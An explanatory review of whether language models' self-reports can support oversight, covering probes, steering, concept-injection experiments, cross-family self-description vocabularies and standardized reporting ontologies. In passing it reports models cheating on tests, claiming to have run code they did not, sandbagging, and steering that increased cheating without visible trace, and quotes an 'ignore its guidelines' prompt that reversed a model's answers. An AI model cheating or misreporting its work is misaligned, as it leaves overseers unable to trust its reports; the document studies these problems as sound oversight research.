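# Model-Specific Self-Descriptions and Standardized Oversight Reporting

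## What does a language model report about itself, and why standardize it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Developers such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI train it first on a very large amount of human writing, and then on examples and rewards that turn it into an assistant. When users ask the assistant about itself, it might answer that it is unsure of a date, that it picked a software library because the rest of the code already used it, or that it never flatters people. A self-report is a statement like these, in which a model describes its own states, reasons or behaviour.

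Overseers (the developers' safety staff, outside evaluators, regulators) are interested in self-reports because other evidence is limited. Models sometimes cheat to pass tests or claim to have run code they didn't run, and transcripts don't always reveal this. Asking a model is easy, but its answers are unreliable. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) suggests this is partly because standard training rewards accurate statements about external facts but not about the model itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two more reasons. First, human writing is full of first-person talk about feelings and deliberation, which a model can reproduce whatever its current state. Second, the assistant is a character the model plays, and the same model can play one character that claims to be conscious and another that denies it.

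Each model family may also have its own self-description idiolect, meaning the words and distinctions it typically uses in self-reports. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a training lineage, such as Llama, Qwen, Claude or GPT. Researchers would need to measure how much these idiolects diverge. If they do, an overseer who reads reports from several families has to work out whether different words mean the same thing, and whether a word used in two reports has the same meaning in both. A reporting ontology, a shared set of categories with definitions, would spare overseers that work, provided the categories meant the same for every model.

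### Looking inside a model

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of steps called layers. Each layer updates the numbers it receives from the previous layer. In the phrase "river bank", the numbers in an early layer might represent little more than the word "bank", while those in a later layer represent that this bank is the edge of a river.

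An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. The list often has thousands of entries, and researchers treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The token "bank" has different activations at layers 5 and 40, and both would change if the sentence were about money instead of rivers.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read one property from a model's activations. To build one for deception, a researcher collects activations from truthful and deceptive answers and fits a rule that separates them. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Caught in the Act*. Their probes' accuracy was close to chance in early layers, highest in middle layers and slightly lower in later ones. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

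Steering tests for use. It means adding a chosen list of numbers, a vector, to the activations while the model runs, and watching what changes in the output. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made such vectors by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For "afraid", leaving aside a later clean-up step, the recipe was

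*v*(afraid) = average activation over the "afraid" stories − average activation across all the emotions.

Researchers can use the same vector to read a model's activations and to steer the model. For example, activation along the "afraid" vector increased as the dose of Tylenol in a user's message rose from safe to dangerous. In a steering experiment, adding the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity lowered its preference for that activity.

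A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while keeping the original ones fixed. If one of the model's tables of weights has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. A rank-32 adapter adds to it the product of two smaller tables, 5,000 by 32 and 32 by 5,000, so developers train only 320,000 numbers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* used a rank-32 adapter to give Qwen3.6-27B an extra role, an "observer" that answers questions about what the assistant did.

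Researchers often score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.9 for cheating will score a random transcript with cheating above a random one without it nine times in ten. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Across five oversight tests, the average AUROC was 0.776 for asking the Qwen assistant a follow-up question, 0.828 for having a more capable outside model read the transcript, and 0.907 for the trained observer. Even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. If one transcript in a thousand is bad, a detector that catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 10% of good ones will raise about a hundred false alarms for each true one.

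### States, reasons and tendencies

After skipping a test, a coding assistant might write "I am under pressure right now", "I skipped the test because the deadline was close", or "I tend to skip tests when deadlines are close". The first is a claim about a momentary internal state, the second about the reason for an action, and the third about a standing behavioural tendency. An overseer has to check each kind of claim differently.

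The claim about a tendency is the easiest to check from outside, using only prompts and outputs. The overseer asks the model to predict its behaviour, then runs it many times and counts how often the behaviour occurs. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did this on a small scale in *Looking Inward*. They asked a model whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options, then gave it that choice in a separate conversation and compared the answers. In one of the nine evaluations in *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user pushes back, and asked it to predict that rate for each subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject. Across all nine evaluations and twelve models, the correlation between direct self-report and measured behaviour was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

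Blandfort and Pawar also ran a control that anyone using such reports should copy. They showed the models the exact test questions, which raised the correlation to 0.24. When they then asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. So even a self-report that predicts behaviour may draw on general knowledge of AI assistants and contain nothing specific to the model that gave it.

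A model's reasons for its behaviour are harder to check, but an overseer can still test them from outside by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Gemma-3-27B, explaining a piece of code, stated that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min". With those names the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers; after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. The experiment would have supported the model's explanation if it had blamed the misleading names. If it had blamed the length of the script instead, the overseer could have tested that by shortening the script and checking whether the error persisted.

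This method is limited because an edit may alter several things at once, and some behaviour changes with any trivial rewording. It also establishes facts only about inputs and outputs. Karvonen and colleagues state explicitly that their explanations do not describe the model's internal computation.

A model's report about a momentary state is hard to check from outside. Behaviour may hint at the state, but many states could produce the same behaviour, and the model may be reading its own earlier text and inferring what a person who wrote it would feel. The overseer needs access to the activations, and can then, for example, add a known state to them and ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) took the activations for a prompt in capital letters, subtracted those for a control prompt, and added the difference to Claude Opus 4.1's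 activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. In one trial it said that it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Even in the successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected and named the concept; it may have made up the other details.

Lindsey's experiment tests whether a self-report is grounded, meaning that it causally depends on the state it describes, so that changing the state changes the report. A report can be true without being grounded. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. Success with one kind of state also doesn't establish success with others. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected vectors for pain, sadness and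 fear into other models, including Llama and Qwen models, and compared the reports with those the models gave from the text alone. The most common answer that mentioned anything at all, "a non-emotional push", appeared in 15 of 120 trials with the fear vector and in 20 of 120 without it. Without the text-only comparison, those 15 answers might have been mistaken for introspection.

### Why overseers want common terms

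The most obvious reason to standardize self-reports is to compare models. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates toward the donation to some degree. Claude models often insisted in their written reasoning that their figure was honest, while Qwen models tended to discuss aiming for the good cause. Anyone who compared only these statements would have judged the Claude models less biased. To make the statements comparable, Betley and colleagues had a separate model sort them into categories such as "admits to bias" and "denies bias". These categories form a small reporting ontology that the tested models had no part in creating. The researchers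 also warn against ranking models by the results, because a smaller bias may only mean that a model cares less about the donation.

Overseers also need to track a model across versions. A change in wording between two releases could mean that the model's states have changed, or only that the developer has trained it to talk differently. Such training can have a large effect. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that variants built on the same base but trained not to refuse did better. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, already asks developers to specify the exact model version they tested, and a self-report would need to include at least the same information.

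Incident reports also need common terms. One company may file a case under "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance) and another under "low effort", and nobody counting cases across companies will know whether to add them together. In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) criticizes current methods for describing the behaviour patterns of AI models "without standardization", and proposes a thirteen-part case report modelled on those in clinical medicine. If the reports include the models' own accounts of what happened, those accounts need common terms too.

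The last motive for standardizing is that evaluators increasingly work with several developers at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its June evaluation of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received updated answers to key claims from the pilot's questionnaire, which is roughly how one form could be reused across versions. But companies answered that questionnaire, and staff at two companies can ask the evaluator what a question means and agree on a reading. Nobody has yet shown that two model families would interpret the same question the same way.

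### One condition or three?

In a hypothetical example, an overseer gives three models from different families the same impossible task of making a failing program pass its tests in ten minutes without changing the tests. Halfway through, the overseer asks each model to describe its current state. Model A answers "tension", Model B answers "competing constraints", and Model C answers "I have no inner states".

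All three models may be in the same condition and differ only in how they tend to phrase things. But "competing constraints" also describes the instructions, so Model B could have produced the phrase by rereading them, without access to anything internal. "Tension" might name an activation pattern that affects what Model A does next, or it might be the word a human would use at this point in the story. Model C's answer may be a trained habit that would be the same in any condition. Such habits vary by model family. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, found that Qwen 3.5 models denied having preferences or experience in 82–95% of conversations, while most of the 115 models surveyed seldom did. A calm tone also doesn't rule out an internal state that affects behavior. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*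 (2026) reports that steering Claude with the "desperate" vector made it cheat more on impossible programming tasks, in some cases with no trace of emotion in the text.

An overseer can only guess whether all three answers belong under "goal conflict" or under three separate headings. There are three main ways to improve on guessing.

Activation alignment fits a map from one model's activations to another model's space, or to a space shared by several models. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) does this for pairs of models with the formula *h*(B) ≈ *W* · *h*(A) + *b*, where *W* is a table of numbers and *b* is a fixed shift. An imposed schema gives every model the same form, scale or list of codes to fill in, like the numeric self-ratings that *Don't Ask* (2026) compares with probes. A trained report format is a structure that developers fine-tune a model to produce, with accuracy or honesty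 as the target. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took a related approach, training one adapter to make many altered versions of Llama-3.3-70B state the behaviours that the researchers had implanted.

Each route can be judged by its fidelity, meaning how much of the information about a model's state reaches overseers in the report, and each can lose some of that information. A map fitted between Models A and C may blur the pattern that mattered. A form with a single box for "conflict" erases any difference between Models A and B. Training could teach Model C to write "tension" whenever a prompt looks stressful, which would make its reports match Model A's without making them more accurate.

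## Do different model families describe themselves in different words?

Different model families do describe themselves in different words, but the largest measured differences are in whether a model claims to have an inner state at all. Models that do describe one use many of the same words across families, and the main evidence for separate vocabularies has serious weaknesses.

### Invented words in Llama and Qwen

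In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) tried to get past the stock answers that assistants give about themselves by asking each model for 1,000 numbered observations, or "pulls", in one output. For each pull, the model had to examine what happens when it processes the question "what are you?", without answering it, and invent words for whatever it found. It could end on one final word or give none. The prompt suggested no words and left the model free to report nothing. Early in one run, Llama 3.1-70B described a brief pause in its processing and named it "Cerebral Hiccup".

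Dadfar sorted the resulting words into groups and counted them in each run. Llama's "loop" group also takes in "recursive" and "circular", and its "surge" group "intensify" and "spike". For Qwen 2.5-32B, "mirror" includes "reflect", and "expand" includes "widen" and "stretch". While the model wrote, Dadfar recorded its activations at one early layer and reduced each to its norm, a single number for its overall size:

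‖*h*‖ = √(*h*₁² + *h*₂² + … + *h*ₙ²)

A run of 10,000 tokens gives a sequence of 10,000 activation norms, one per token. The maximum norm is the peak size of the activations. Autocorrelation measures how well each norm predicts the next, and low-frequency power measures how strongly the norms rise and fall in slow waves. Across 50 runs per model, Dadfar checked whether runs with more words from a group also scored higher on one of these measures.

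| Model | Word group | Activation measure | Correlation, examining itself (50 runs) | Correlation, describing other things (25 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | loop | autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Llama | surge | maximum norm | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Qwen | mirror | low-frequency power | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | expand | low-frequency power | 0.58 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | resonance | maximum norm | 0.54 | 0.16 |

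The last column shows a control in which Dadfar had the models write about outside subjects that call for the same words, such as roller coasters and knitting for "loop" and lakes for "mirror". Llama used about nine times as many "loop" words in this writing as in self-examination (39 per run against 4.4), but the count no longer correlated with autocorrelation. Dadfar concludes that such words track the model's processing only while it examines itself. Dadfar acknowledges that "surge" failed this test, because its correlation was higher for subjects like ocean waves and financial markets than for self-examination.

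The two vocabularies overlap more than the table suggests. Both models wrote "loop", "surge", "shimmer" and "resonance". They differ in which word groups correlated with an activation measure, so the contrast between Llama's "loop" and Qwen's "mirror" depends on how reliable those correlations are.

The Llama correlation is doubtful. Dadfar formed the word groups from words that models had already produced and did not preregister them. The categories did come from an earlier study of other models, before there was any activation data, and all nine correlations that Dadfar counts as planned survive a correction for multiple comparisons. But Dadfar also reports pairs outside those nine that failed, such as "pulse" with low-frequency power. With this many words and half a dozen measures, some pairs would correlate by chance in 50 runs.

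The control word "pull" is a bigger problem. Dadfar counted ten ordinary words in the same Llama runs, and "pull" correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, against 0.44 for "loop", a difference too small to be meaningful with 50 runs. Dadfar sets "pull" aside as a word that belongs to the method, but its correlation is what we would expect if repetitive text explained both results. A run that keeps producing short numbered lines in the same form may well have regular activations because the text is regular. The model also processes that text as it writes, and might call it a loop for the same reason a human reader would. Its use of "loop" would then accurately describe the text without being evidence that the model has access to anything internal.

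The roller-coaster control doesn't settle this. Judging by the example Dadfar prints, those texts were ordinary essays rather than lists of a thousand near-identical steps. The control was also small. With 25 runs against 50, the difference between correlations of 0.05 and 0.44 has a p-value of about 0.10, so it could easily be chance. The same calculation gives about 0.002 for Qwen's "mirror" and "expand", so those results are stronger. A better control would ask for 1,000 numbered observations of a roller coaster and record the activations. Dadfar did use the numbered format for an outside subject, a forest at dawn, but only with closed models, whose activations outsiders can't record. Dadfar also proposes checking whether autocorrelation rises in passages where "loop" occurs, but repetitive passages would pass that test too.

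### The effect of one sentence in the prompt

Dadfar's result on framing doesn't depend on these correlations. Dadfar built a steering vector by taking Llama's average activation when it used "glint" to describe itself and subtracting its average when it used the word to describe light on a lake. Adding such a vector to Llama 70B raised the number of introspective words per 1,000 characters from 13.8 to 16.6. With a second prompt describing the model as statistical pattern-matching with no interiority, the figure was 10.5 without steering and 13.6 with it.

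A sentence of framing in the prompt changed the vocabulary at least as much as steering the model's activations did. Dadfar measures the effects in standard deviations, and by that measure the prompt change had about twice the effect of steering (1.17 against 0.59). In raw word counts, the two effects were close (3.3 words against about 2.9). The two measures differ because the steered runs varied more.

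The effect was stronger in closed models. Dadfar ran the same exercise with Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking. Under the neutral prompt, all 34 final words were about experience, such as "wondering" and "searching". Under the prompt that denied any inner life, 91% of the 37 final words were mechanical, such as "process".

### Words that the families share

Those three closed models, Claude, GPT and Grok, also shared much of their vocabulary, including "shimmer", "pulse", "resonance", "loop" and "fold". Dadfar argues that this overlap is hard to explain as retrieval from training data, because models trained on different text should have diverged. But developers draw on many of the same sources, including Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl, as Sun, Yin and colleagues note in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025). All three models could have picked up the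 same literary way of writing about minds.

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, tested for convergence more directly, with seven models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. They first gave each model an instruction to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input. After the model had responded, they asked it to describe its current state in exactly five adjectives. For comparison, they asked for the adjectives after a history-writing task, after a request for ideas about consciousness, and with no lead-in at all. They collected about 20 sets of adjectives per model in each condition. Three of their sample answers show the pattern:

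| Model | After the self-focus instruction | With no lead-in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | alert, recursive, present, attentive, self-referential | functional, attentive, responsive, analytical, disembodied |
| GPT-4.1 | concentrated, recursive, reflexive, present, singular | artificial, responsive, analytical, objective, unemotional |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | focused, present, recursive, self-referential, disciplined | computational, informational, responsive, immaterial, analytical |

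To measure the overlap, Berg and colleagues turned each set into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compared every pair of sets. On their scale, 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.657 after the self-focus instruction, 0.628 after the history task, 0.603 with no lead-in and 0.587 after the request for ideas about consciousness. Berg and colleagues suggest the models may be settling into a shared state.

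A simpler explanation is that the models were repeating the prompt. The prompt mentions a self-referential loop, focus and the present state, and includes an instruction to remain disciplined. The models described themselves with adjectives based on all of these. After the history task, they similarly called themselves "historical" and "informative". The statistics also overstate the result. The significance test treats the 9,591 pairs in the self-focus condition as independent, but they come from only about 140 answers. About one pair in seven compares two answers from the same model, which isn't evidence of agreement between families.

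The answers with no lead-in are more useful to an overseer. "Analytical" appears in the sample answer of all seven models, and "responsive" in six. So when asked for five adjectives without a lead-in, Claude, GPT and Gemini already share a stock and rather uninformative self-description.

### Affirming, hedging and denying

Families differ much more in whether they deny having preferences or experience than in the words they use to describe themselves. DeTure surveyed 115 models in three-turn conversations. Each model named a creative prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, wrote the piece, and then answered questions about what its thinking had been like. Llama models, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never denied having preferences or experience. OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, denied having them in more than 80% of conversations, and the Qwen 3.5 models did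 so at a similar rate.

Seventeen models accepted the premise of the first question but often denied having experience in the later survey. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of first turns but denied experience in 85% of surveys, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 50%. Which families look alike therefore depends on the question the overseer asks. The categories are also coarse. Another language model assigned the labels, and DeTure warns that it may have given answers calling the matter uncertain the same label as flat denials.

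DeTure argues that the denial is shallow, because models that deny having preferences still choose to write about thresholds, archives and erasure. That analysis covered 100 creative prompts, all from conversations in which the model had denied having preferences. Without comparable prompts from models that didn't deny having preferences, it can't show that these themes are linked to denial.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced where such answers come from. Šekrst mainly studied a small, one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose developer has released checkpoints (copies of the model saved throughout training). She gave each checkpoint the same forty items and counted phrases in the training text.

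The phrase "as an AI language model" was rare in OLMo's text for pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, at 0.28 occurrences per billion tokens. Šekrst had expected OLMo to learn the habit of denial in this phase anyway, from web pages that quote chatbots, but it had not done so after four trillion tokens. The pretrained model could write a chatbot's lines but did not answer as a chatbot by default, and 74% of its first-person statements as an AI came when it was continuing a story about an AI.

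Two later stages changed that. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example dialogues that people selected. The phrase occurred 2,664 times per billion tokens in these dialogues. After this stage, the share of answers in which OLMo referred to itself as an AI rose from 2% to 31%, and the probability that it would complete "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings" rose from 0.1% to 25%. The second stage, preference optimization, shows the model pairs of answers and shifts it towards the one the developer's process marked as better. This cut the share of answers claiming consciousness when OLMo was asked about it directly from 25% to 12%. In the released model, the share was 8%.

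Nobody checks the model's internal state when writing the dialogues or ranking the answers, so other choices could have produced a model that affirms it is conscious or one that hedges. OLMo hedged in only 12 of 1,250 answers. Šekrst points out that Anthropic, in its published constitution, asks Claude to express uncertainty about its consciousness, so Claude's hedging may be as much a trained habit as OLMo's denial.

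How OLMo describes itself also depends on the prompt. The released model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers when asked "Are you conscious?", but said yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When Šekrst removed the chat template (the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak), OLMo referred to itself as an AI in 5% of answers, down from 34%. This OLMo has one billion parameters and may be less stable than a frontier model, so these figures don't apply directly to frontier models.

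But Berg and colleagues found that much bigger models changed their answers greatly depending on the prompt. When asked about direct subjective experience with no lead-in, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and both Gemini models never claimed any, but after the self-focus instruction they claimed it in 66–100% of trials. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet behaved the same way, while Claude 4 Opus claimed experience in every trial even without the instruction. The way a model describes itself can evidently reverse between two versions in one family, so "how Claude describes itself" is too broad a category for a report.

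*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) reaches a conclusion similar to Šekrst's from a questionnaire given to 206 models with downloadable weights. It reports that post-training installs a persona and separately limits what the model attributes to itself. The assistants answered through their chat templates and the pretrained models did not, so comparisons between the two groups mix the effect of training with the effect of format. The evidence for the limiting effect avoids this problem because it comes only from comparisons among post-trained models.

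### Is this more than ordinary style?

Model families write differently on every subject, so their self-descriptions would differ somewhat even if they wrote about themselves the same way they write about everything else. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 answers from each of five chat models and trained a classifier to name the source. It was right on 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was still 88.9% after they removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, and 91.4% after another model paraphrased the answers. Some of the clues were ordinary phrases, such as "certainly" and "overall", which ChatGPT favoured, and "according to" and "based on", which Claude favoured.

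*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) extended this to eight families. Its simpler classifier reached 81% accuracy, against 12.5% for guessing. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy was only 61–72%, where guessing gives 50%, so related models do sound more alike. Accuracy was 95% for arguments and advice but 36% when the model had to rewrite a given text, because rewriting leaves less room for a model's own habits. Five adjectives, one per line, also leave very little room, so the format that Berg and colleagues chose could make models look alike even if their states differ.

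None of these studies shows whether families differ more in self-descriptions than in other writing. A fair test would collect two sets of texts from each family, one describing the model itself and one describing something else, such as a human colleague in the same situation. Both sets would need texts of the same length, written under equally loose instructions. If a classifier identified the families equally well from both sets, the families would have no distinctive way of describing themselves beyond their ordinary style.

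The denial rates suggest that the families differ in more than style, since favoring "certainly" over "according to" doesn't turn a claim to have preferences into a denial. The families may also differ in the topics they raise. *Existential Indifference* (2026) gave two families the same self-description prompt, and 36 of 100 GPT-4o answers expressed a wish to continue, improve or gain capabilities, compared with none of 300 Claude answers. But GPT-4o was about a year older than the Claude models, so the difference could be between generations rather than families.

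A model's style and its self-descriptions seem to share one source, the fine-tuning text. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. If self-descriptions behave like other prose, a developer could make its model sound like a rival's, or unlike its own predecessor, just by changing the fine-tuning data.

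### Four sources of difference

In the earlier example of the impossible programming task, Model A reported "tension", Model B "competing constraints", and Model C "I have no inner states". These answers could differ because of style, trained policy, framing or the models' internal states. An overseer can test for each of these causes.

The overseer can check whether the difference in wording is only stylistic by asking Model B to describe a human programmer in the same position. If Model B also writes "competing constraints" about the human, the phrase is probably its usual way of describing conflict and may cover the same cases as Model A's "tension".

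Model C's answer looks like trained policy. To test this, the overseer can ask the same question after an easy task with no conflict in it. If Model C gives the same answer, that answer carries no information about the hard task. If the developer shares checkpoints, the overseer can also look for the training stage at which the answer first became the default, as Šekrst did for OLMo.

Giving all three models the same prompt doesn't rule out framing effects, because a prompt that mentions pressure might lead Model A to repeat the idea and Model C to deny it. Šekrst proposes that a self-report should count as evidence about a model's inner states only if it stays the same when the question is reframed, even if the new wording presupposes the opposite answer. The overseer could say "since you are under no strain" in one version of the prompt and "since you are under great strain" in another.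 If Model A reports tension only in the second, it is following the prompt.

If the answers still differ after all this, the models may be in different states, or they may divide up their states differently, so that no single term in Model A's vocabulary matches Model B's. The difference alone doesn't prove either explanation, and the overseer would still have to show that the reports are grounded. Dadfar came closest to this with "shimmer". In 70 paired runs of Llama, with and without steering, the increase in "shimmer" words correlated at 0.36 with the increase in how much the activation norms varied. However, the steering vector was built to bring out introspective language in general, so it could have raised both the word count and the variation. Dadfar also didn't steer Qwen, so we don't know whether a comparable change there would bring out "shimmer", "mirror" or neither.

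## Do a model's words about itself track what happens inside it?

Translating self-reports is useful only if they carry information about the model's internal states. If Model A writes "tension" after every prompt that looks difficult, whatever its activations are doing, even a perfect translation would give overseers no information about those activations. Overseers therefore first need to know which self-reports depend on the states they describe. For the internal states that researchers have tested, most reports don't, although some large models can detect tampering with their activations.

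### Four ways a self-report can fail

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The first is accuracy, which a model fails if it claims knowledge it lacks or misdescribes how it did a sum. The second is grounding, meaning the report must depend on the model's actual state. Model C's "I have no inner states" fails this condition if Model C would write it in any state.

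The third condition, internality, requires the state to affect the report inside the model, without passing through text the model has already written. After a user talks a model out of its safety rules, the model may say that something is wrong with it, but it could have inferred this from its own strange replies, as could an overseer reading the transcript.

The last condition is metacognitive representation, which means that the model internally represents a fact about its own state before stating it. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model naturally begins with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" the most likely next word. The answer is accurate, but the model did not represent this fact about itself until it had finished the sentence.

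Overseers might not care much about this condition. The online critique *Introspection or entropy?* uses the example of a thermometer, whose reading is accurate and grounded without any awareness, and overseers would welcome a similar instrument for goal conflict. But a word that merely slips out shows at most which topic is active, not whether the state is unusual or whether it influenced a decision.

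### Concept injection

Lindsey's injection experiment tests grounding by giving the model a known state. For the main trials, he made vectors for 50 random words. To make the vector for "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded its activation at one layer, on the last token before its reply. He then subtracted the average activation for other words.

Lindsey then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials, and asked it to say whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials he added the vector, multiplied by a strength factor, at the same layer, from just before the trial heading to the end of the reply. A second model graded the replies, counting one as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because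 the vector makes the model more likely to write the concept's word, and a model that had already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text.

The success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is for injections at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials. A "yes" is therefore much more informative than a "no". If a model says yes on 20% of injection trials and never otherwise, a "no" lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to about 44%. One denial showed the influence of the injected vector for "ocean", with the model reporting no injected thought but adding that the ocean remained calm.

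The result also depends on explaining the experiment to the model, and in a real incident nobody would have told it what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognized the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it had intended its own reply, which is closer to what an overseer would ask. He had inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the reply, and the model called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations that preceded the word, the model accepted it as intentional. Its claim about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text, as grounding requires. The claim was also false, because Lindsey had supplied both the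 word and the "intention".

### Does "yes" mean that the model noticed something?

The simplest objection is that an injection makes a model more likely to answer yes to anything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tested this with logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. The measure was

Δ = [logit(yes) − logit(no)] with injection − [logit(yes) − logit(no)] without.

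If the model detects the injection, Δ should be large for the question about injected thoughts and close to zero for unrelated questions. Instead, Δ was about the same for both, and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same result for small open models.

Lindsey had checked for this by injecting vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers. But counting answers can miss a shift toward "yes" that is too small to change the answer. Suppose an injection adds 4 to the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. For a question about injected thoughts, that difference might go from −2 to +2, which raises the probability of "yes" from 12% to 88%. For "Is the Earth flat?", it might go from −8 to −4, which keeps the probability of "yes" below 2%.

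*Introspection or entropy?* compares these shifts in 14 open models. The average difference between the detection question and factual questions was close to zero (0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16). Individual models varied widely, from +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion, so the average describes individual models poorly. The injections also pushed several models towards "no" on questions such as "Is the Earth round?". This looks more like a loss of confidence in whatever answer the model would have given than a preference for "yes".

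Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They also asked absurd questions in the same format as the real question about injected thoughts. At one setting, Qwen reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so some detection remains after allowing for its bias toward answering yes, at least in the layers where that bias is weak.

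The remaining evidence is that the models can detect a disturbance, but there is little sign that they can identify it. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen reported a detection in up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, but never named the right concept in more than 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The mistakes didn't resemble the injected concepts, as they should have if the models had partial access to the content. Even the correct answers may come from the injected vector making its own word more likely. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) does report that a Qwen-32B model's answers carried information about which of nine concepts had been injected, up to 1.05 bits where perfect identification would give about 3.2. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this design can't distinguish recognition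 of a concept from the vector making that concept's word more likely.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether the models detect a change in their activations at all. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something about this is odd" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct report doesn't show which of the two the model detected. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often labelled these as cases of altered activations, even when instructed to tell the two apart. If an overseer's form had a box for "disturbed internal state", these models might tick it because of a strange prompt.

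### What the mechanism shows

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma3-27B arrives at a "yes" through its features, which are patterns in the model's activations that respond to particular kinds of content. Some late-layer features, called gates, promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many earlier features, each sensitive to disturbances in its own direction, and together these reduce the gates' activity. Resetting the gates to their no-injection values during an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Ablating the features that most promote "yes" made no meaningful difference.

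They also tested whether the vectors only push the model along a single "yes" direction. If they did, a vector and its exact opposite could never both produce a detection, but for pairs of easily detected concepts, both directions produced one 23% of the time. This rules out the simplest form of the objection. A subtler form is still possible, because many of the gates are active around negative answers in general, and turning them down might also weaken a "no" to other questions.

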